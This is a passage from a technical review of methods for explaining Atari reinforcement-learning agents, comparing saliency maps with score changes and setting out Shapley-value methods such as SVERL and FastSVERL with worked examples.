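For object masking, the correlations range from 0.041 to 0.274. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so even 0.274 corresponds to less than 8 per cent. The paper's text describes these correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but its table lists very small p-values for three of the four. The p-values are of little use in any case, because they match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, although the accumulated reward barely changes from one step to the next.

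The saliency maps correctly showed that the agent relied on the digits, since changing them hurt its play. But the level of saliency gave almost no indication of how much each change would hurt its play. This is understandable because object masking measures how the output responds when the digits are covered, and a policy may respond just as strongly to covering a wrong number as a right one.

The researchers also tested whether enemies near the player were more salient than distant ones, as the maps had seemed to show. With object masking, they found no consistent relation between distance and saliency in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect. The blur maps showed a weak relation for all five enemies in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but it largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

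Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool that can suggest hypotheses, but that an explanation needs other evidence. Their experiments show that the maps can mislead, but cover only two games and one training algorithm, which is too few to establish how often this happens.

### Recent comparisons of maps and scores

Many recent evaluations still compare maps with something other than the score. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how well the regions that agents respond to match the pixels that matter for the task. An agent that relied on a distracting background would do poorly even if its map were accurate, so this measure evaluates the agent more than the map. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses attention maps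 to mask observations from six games and measures how accurately a model can still predict the player's action.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare saliency maps with changes in score. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, a DQN variant called QR-DQN, A2C and PPO. Their main mapping method divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. They then add up the saliency within each object and average it over 50 images to get each object's share of the total.

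In Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60 per cent of the saliency for the DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20 per cent for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents scored about the same as before. As a control, they altered the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect on any of the algorithms. Three other mapping methods also showed that the DQN and QR-DQN agents were unusually sensitive to the bricks.

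The PPO result agrees with that of Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, whose PPO agents did no worse with red bricks. The comparison is good evidence that saliency maps can help predict which agents a change will harm, but it covers only one game and one contrast between two pairs of algorithms. The loss was not proportional to the saliency, since agents with a fifth of their saliency on the bricks lost nothing. These agents may have used the bricks' positions but not their colour, and a saliency map doesn't separate the two.

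Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with two balls and ran trials in which an agent could reach only one of them. Agents most often went for the ball with the higher saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Some agents received no reward for the second ball, but it still had some saliency and they sometimes played it.

These findings are compatible with the Amidar study. Beylier and colleagues tested different agents on the same change, whereas Atrey and colleagues tested the same kind of agent on different changes. Saliency may indicate which agents are sensitive to a feature without indicating how much a particular change to that feature will lower their scores. To test this more fully, researchers could alter every object in a game in turn, including the ball and paddle, and check whether the objects whose alteration lowers an agent's score the most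 are also the most salient.

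## Dividing a score difference among features

When a researcher alters each object in turn, the resulting drops in the agent's score may not add up to the drop when all the objects are altered together, as with Srivastava and colleagues' repainted houses. The totals differ because features interact, meaning that the effect of losing one depends on which others the agent can still see.

### Redundant and jointly needed features

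Suppose an agent can use two cues, A and B, and scores 0 when it sees neither. In one game either cue alone is enough for the full score of 10, and in another the agent needs both.

| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither cue | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A only | 10 | 0 |
| Score with B only | 10 | 0 |
| Score with both | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 10 |
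| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 10 |

In the first game, removing one cue at a time makes both seem irrelevant, although the agent loses its entire score without them. In the second, the two losses add up to 20, twice the loss from removing both cues together. Adding one cue to a blank screen gives the opposite pattern, with gains of 10 and 10 in the first game and 0 and 0 in the second.

Both kinds of interaction can occur in Pong. The ball and the opponent's paddle are redundant if the agent can locate the ball from either one. If the agent has to know which way the ball is moving, it needs the ball's positions in two successive frames together.

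### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing such a total in 1953, for players who share the proceeds of a cooperative game. For agents, the players are features. Let v(C) be the score when the agent can see only the features in the set C. This v is the *characteristic function*. With n features, the *Shapley value* of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)),

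where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. To see what the formula does, imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change in score when it appears. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before i, so φᵢ is the feature's average credit.

Two cues can appear in only two orders. The first cue to appear gets 10 if either is enough, the second gets 10 if the agent needs both, and the other cue gets 0. Each cue comes first in one of the two orders, so averaging over them gives each cue a Shapley value of 5 in both games.

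Shapley proved that no other division satisfies these four rules:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the score with all features minus the score with none.
- *Symmetry*: two features that always add the same amount get the same value.
- *Nullity*: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if a score is a weighted sum of two others, so are its Shapley values.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with two parties of 49 members and one of 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party's Shapley value is one third. Similarly, a two-pixel ball can have as high a Shapley value as a much larger paddle.

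Both games give Shapley values of 5 and 5, but a designer could do without one cue in the first game without lowering the score, while doing so in the second would lose the whole score. Two unrelated cues worth 5 points each would also have values of 5 and 5. The four scores distinguish these cases, because v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither) equals −10 for redundant cues, 10 for jointly needed ones and 0 for unrelated ones. The scores are therefore worth reporting along with the Shapley values.

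A feature's value also depends on what else the agent can use. For example, a Pong agent might score 35 points above the floor if it sees its own paddle and either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and score at the floor otherwise. If the three objects are revealed one at a time, the agent's own paddle raises the score in four of the six possible orders, and each of the other objects does so in one. Its own paddle is therefore worth 23.3 points, and the ball and the opponent's paddle are worth 5.8 each. If the agent could not use the opponent's paddle, the ball would be worth 17.5.

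### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

The Shapley formula works for any quantity that depends on the visible features, so a researcher has to choose which quantity to divide. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek introduced SVERL, a method for agents, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), and their 2025 framework separates three quantities. *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent chooses a certain action. The *outcome* is the return the agent can expect. A *prediction* is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer.

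All three require a rule for what happens when the agent can't see a feature. SVERL averages over the situations that the agent normally visits:

π_C(a | s) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′).

Here s is the current state, s_C is the part still visible, and p(s′ | s_C) is how often the agent is in state s′ when the visible features have these values. If the agent moves up in 70 per cent of the visited states that match the visible features, it moves up with probability 0.7 when the rest is hidden. Among all rules that use only the visible features, this one has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy's action probabilities. It needs no retraining, and the policy never receives an unfamiliar image.

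The three characteristic functions follow from this rule:

- For behaviour, v(C) is π_C(a | s), the probability of action a in state s.
- For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return from s if the agent follows π_C whenever it is in s and its original policy everywhere else.
- For predictions, v(C) is the average estimated return over visited states that match the visible features.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the differences with a vehicle that follows road signs at two junctions. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each move costs one point and reaching the destination earns ten. Both turns at the first junction lead to equally short routes, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip in failure. In this example the sign's direction and its distance always have the same Shapley value as each other:

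| Target | Value of each feature, first junction | Value of each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the vehicle turns but not its return, so the outcome values are zero. The prediction values are negative because the sign shows that the destination is still far away, which lowers the estimate from an average of 8.5 to 8.

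### Credit for features the policy ignores

The vehicle in this example follows the arrow and does not use the distance, yet the averaging rule gives the two features equal credit for its behaviour. On this route, 10 miles always appears with a right arrow and 2 miles with a left one, so either feature identifies the junction and the rule treats them as redundant.

A positive value therefore does not show that the agent relies on a feature. In Pong, SVERL would give the ball a positive value even if the agent tracked only the opponent's paddle, because the ball and the paddle move together.

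Researchers can avoid this by drawing the hidden features at random from other states, independently of the visible ones. A feature that the policy never uses then gets exactly zero. But the draw can produce impossible combinations, such as a ball at the top of the screen with the opponent's paddle at the bottom, and the policy's response to these may mean little. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first rule for that reason. Covert, Lundberg and Lee also favour it in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), arguing that only this rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

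Researchers can average over matching states to measure how informative a feature is about what the agent does. Independent draws come closer to measuring how much the agent relies on the feature, but they need the same controls for unfamiliar images as a score test.

### Why a value estimate does not explain performance

Before SVERL, several researchers applied SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, to networks that estimate future reward. Beechey and colleagues showed in 2023 that the results do not explain how well an agent performs, although they look as if they do.

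Their example is a grid of four squares in which the best move is always north. The return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. For an agent in a lower square, the calculation runs as follows:

1. With neither coordinate visible, the estimated return is the average over all four squares, 8.5.
2. With only the horizontal coordinate x visible, the agent could be in the lower or the upper square of that column, so the estimate is still 8.5.
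3. With the vertical coordinate y visible, the estimate is 8, whether or not x is visible.
4. Revealing y therefore changes the estimate by −0.5 in either order, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

The agent would go north and collect 8 points whatever it could see, so y contributes nothing to its performance. The −0.5 measures how an observer's estimate changes when the observer learns where the agent is.

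Dividing the estimated return among features can also give no credit to features the agent needs. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its estimated return is zero in every position, and every square has a Shapley value of zero. But when the opponent has two marks in a line, the agent needs to see them to block the third square. SVERL's outcome version gives those two squares the highest values.

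Shapley values for behaviour don't explain performance either. In another of their grids, x contributed more than y to the probability of the best move in one square. But x also made the worst move more likely, so the two contributed equally to the return.

### The closest relative of a score test

Of the three targets, only the outcome measures how losing information affects the agent's reward, as a score test does. But the outcome version in the 2025 framework hides features in one state at a time. In Pong, the agent has many chances to correct its position, so hiding the ball for a single step would usually not reduce its reward. The ball could have a value near zero at almost every step, even for an agent that could not play without it.

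The 2023 paper includes a global version that is closer to a score test. The agent follows π_C in every state, so a hidden feature stays hidden for the whole episode. The researcher then averages the resulting Shapley values over the states that the original agent visits. In a small grid where the best move is east in one square and north elsewhere, the global values were 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

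The global version still differs from a score test in two ways. It averages the policy's actions instead of changing its input images, and it measures returns from all the states the agent visits, whereas a score counts reward from the start of a game. Beechey and colleagues considered averaging over starting states only, but rejected this because it gives those states undue weight.

Averaging feature values over visited states works only for outcomes. The 2025 framework includes a proof that, for behaviour and predictions, every feature's average value is zero. Each value measures a departure from the agent's average, and these departures cancel out over all the visited states.

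Outcome values can be negative, which corresponds to a score that rises when the researcher hides a feature. In a taxi game, for instance, knowing the destination lowered the agent's expected return when it had not yet picked up its passenger. An agent that could see the destination but not the passenger was more likely to drive to the destination first.

People can easily find a convincing explanation for a Shapley value, even when the value is wrong. In the taxi game, the 2023 paper reported that the vertical coordinate contributed more than the horizontal one, and attributed this to the penalty for trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. The researchers had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, and the 2025 framework corrects the result. They note that their explanation had considered only some of the feature combinations that are averaged to compute a Shapley value.

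### The number of subsets

The Shapley formula uses v(C) for every subset of features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Removing one feature at a time requires only n + 1 scores, one for the original input and one for each altered version. With four features, the full Shapley calculation requires 16 scores, and with ten it requires 1,024. If each of the 7,056 pixels in an Atari agent's image were a feature, the number of subsets would have more than 2,000 digits.

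Outcomes take the most computation to divide among features. Each subset of features changes how the agent acts, so the researcher has to run new episodes for each subset or estimate what would happen in them. Beechey and colleagues describe a 16-square version of Minesweeper, with about 175,000 states, as near the limit for exact values, and even there they estimated the returns by running episodes.

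In November 2025, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, published a faster method, FastSVERL, which replaces most of these calculations with trained networks:

1. The first network receives a state in which a special marker replaces the hidden features, and learns to predict the original policy's action probabilities. Many states look the same once features are hidden, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is π_C.
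2. For outcomes, a second network learns the expected return for any combination of state and hidden features.
3. A final network outputs the Shapley values of all features at once. Training adjusts them so that, for each sampled subset C, the values of its features add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set.
4. A correction spreads any remaining error equally over the features, so that the values add up to the right total.

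To check the accuracy, the researchers used a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, for which they could calculate exact values. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, but this means a typical error could be up to 0.1, which would be large for a value such as the 0.25 in the road-sign example. The final network was less accurate when it learned from the earlier networks' estimates than when it learned from exact values.

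For behaviour, the researchers also tried a version without the first network. Each time the calculation needs an average over matching states, this version uses one of them at random, and the errors average out during training. It halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of a network trained on exact values.

They then applied the method to behaviour in larger versions of Mastermind, with 24, 30 and 36 features. With 36 features there are about 69 billion subsets and at least 280 billion states, but training took roughly the same number of updates in all three versions. In one example, the clues that determined the secret code had the most influence and the unused rows had almost none. This is plausible, but exact values are infeasible to compute at this size, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown even though the networks converged stably.

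### From board squares to images

These tests used features such as grid coordinates, board squares and clues, not pixels, so they do not show that the method works for an agent that plays from images. Beechey and colleagues say in the 2023 paper that SVERL may be hard to interpret with the thousands of features in vision, and suggest calculating values for groups of features instead. In Pong, the groups could be the ball, the two paddles and the displayed score.

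Grouping reduces the number of subsets, but hiding a feature remains a problem. SVERL does this by averaging over visited states in which all the visible features are the same, so it needs matches other than the original state. An agent playing Mastermind often sees the same clues again, but two camera frames almost never match exactly, even with one object hidden. If a frame matches only itself, the average contains only the original action, and hiding the object appears to have no effect.

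Beechey and Şimşek call this a key challenge for states described by continuous numbers and suggest training a model of which states the agent visits. For images, such a model would have to generate plausible versions of the hidden parts. It could leave out the ball, as the plain VAE did in Pong, and this error would carry over into the Shapley values.

### Three choices behind every method

Covert and colleagues compared 26 methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, that explain a model by removing features from its input. They found that three choices define each method: how it removes features, which output it examines, and how it summarises each feature's effect. The other rows of this table describe methods outside their list using the same three choices.

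| Method | How it removes information | Output | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction test | A decoder rebuilds the whole image from a short code | Score over whole episodes | One score difference or score recovery |
| Altered-observation test | The researcher masks, removes or changes one feature in every frame | Score, or counts of each kind of failure | Loss from changing that feature |
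| Blur saliency map | Blurs one region of one frame | Raw outputs for all actions | Sum of squared changes for each region |
| Occlusion map | Covers one square of one frame | One output, such as the chosen action's Q-value | Change for each square |
| RISE | Hides many random parts of one frame | One output | Average output when a pixel is visible |
| LIME | Hides combinations of patches in one frame | One output | Weight of each patch in a simple additive model |
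| SVERL, behaviour | Averages over visited states that match the visible features | Probability of one action | Shapley values |
| SVERL, prediction | Same averaging | Estimated return | Shapley values |
| SVERL, outcome in one state | Same averaging, in that state only | Expected return | Shapley values |
| SVERL, global outcome | Same averaging, in every state | Expected return | Shapley values |

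The reconstruction test fits this scheme least well. Covert and colleagues define their methods as ones that remove distinct groups of features, but a decoder can weaken every part of the image a little, and the researcher does not choose which parts it weakens. Without a list of removed features, the researcher has nothing to divide the score difference among.

Blurring has a milder version of this problem. Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove a feature, because the blurred region still depends on its original pixels. Blurring can erase a small ball but leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains almost unchanged, so a low score for such an object on a blur map may mean only that the blur failed to hide it.

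RISE, LIME and the Shapley value all hide features in combination, so they can detect redundant cues that an occlusion map misses. When scoring a feature, RISE ignores the outputs produced with that feature hidden. Subtracting the average output with the feature hidden from the average with it visible gives the *Banzhaf value*, which weights all subsets equally. Banzhaf values need not add up to the total difference. In the parliament example, each of the three parties has a Banzhaf value of one half, so the values add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

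The three choices are independent, so researchers can combine them in new ways. For a Pong agent, they could paint out every combination of the ball, the two paddles and the displayed score, measure the agent's score for each, and calculate Shapley values. Playing 20 games with each of the 16 combinations would take 320 games. If single-game scores had the standard deviation of 12.6 points assumed earlier, each Shapley value would have a margin of error of about ±3.2 points, compared with ±8 for the difference between two averages of 20 games. The margin is smaller because each Shapley value uses all 320 games.
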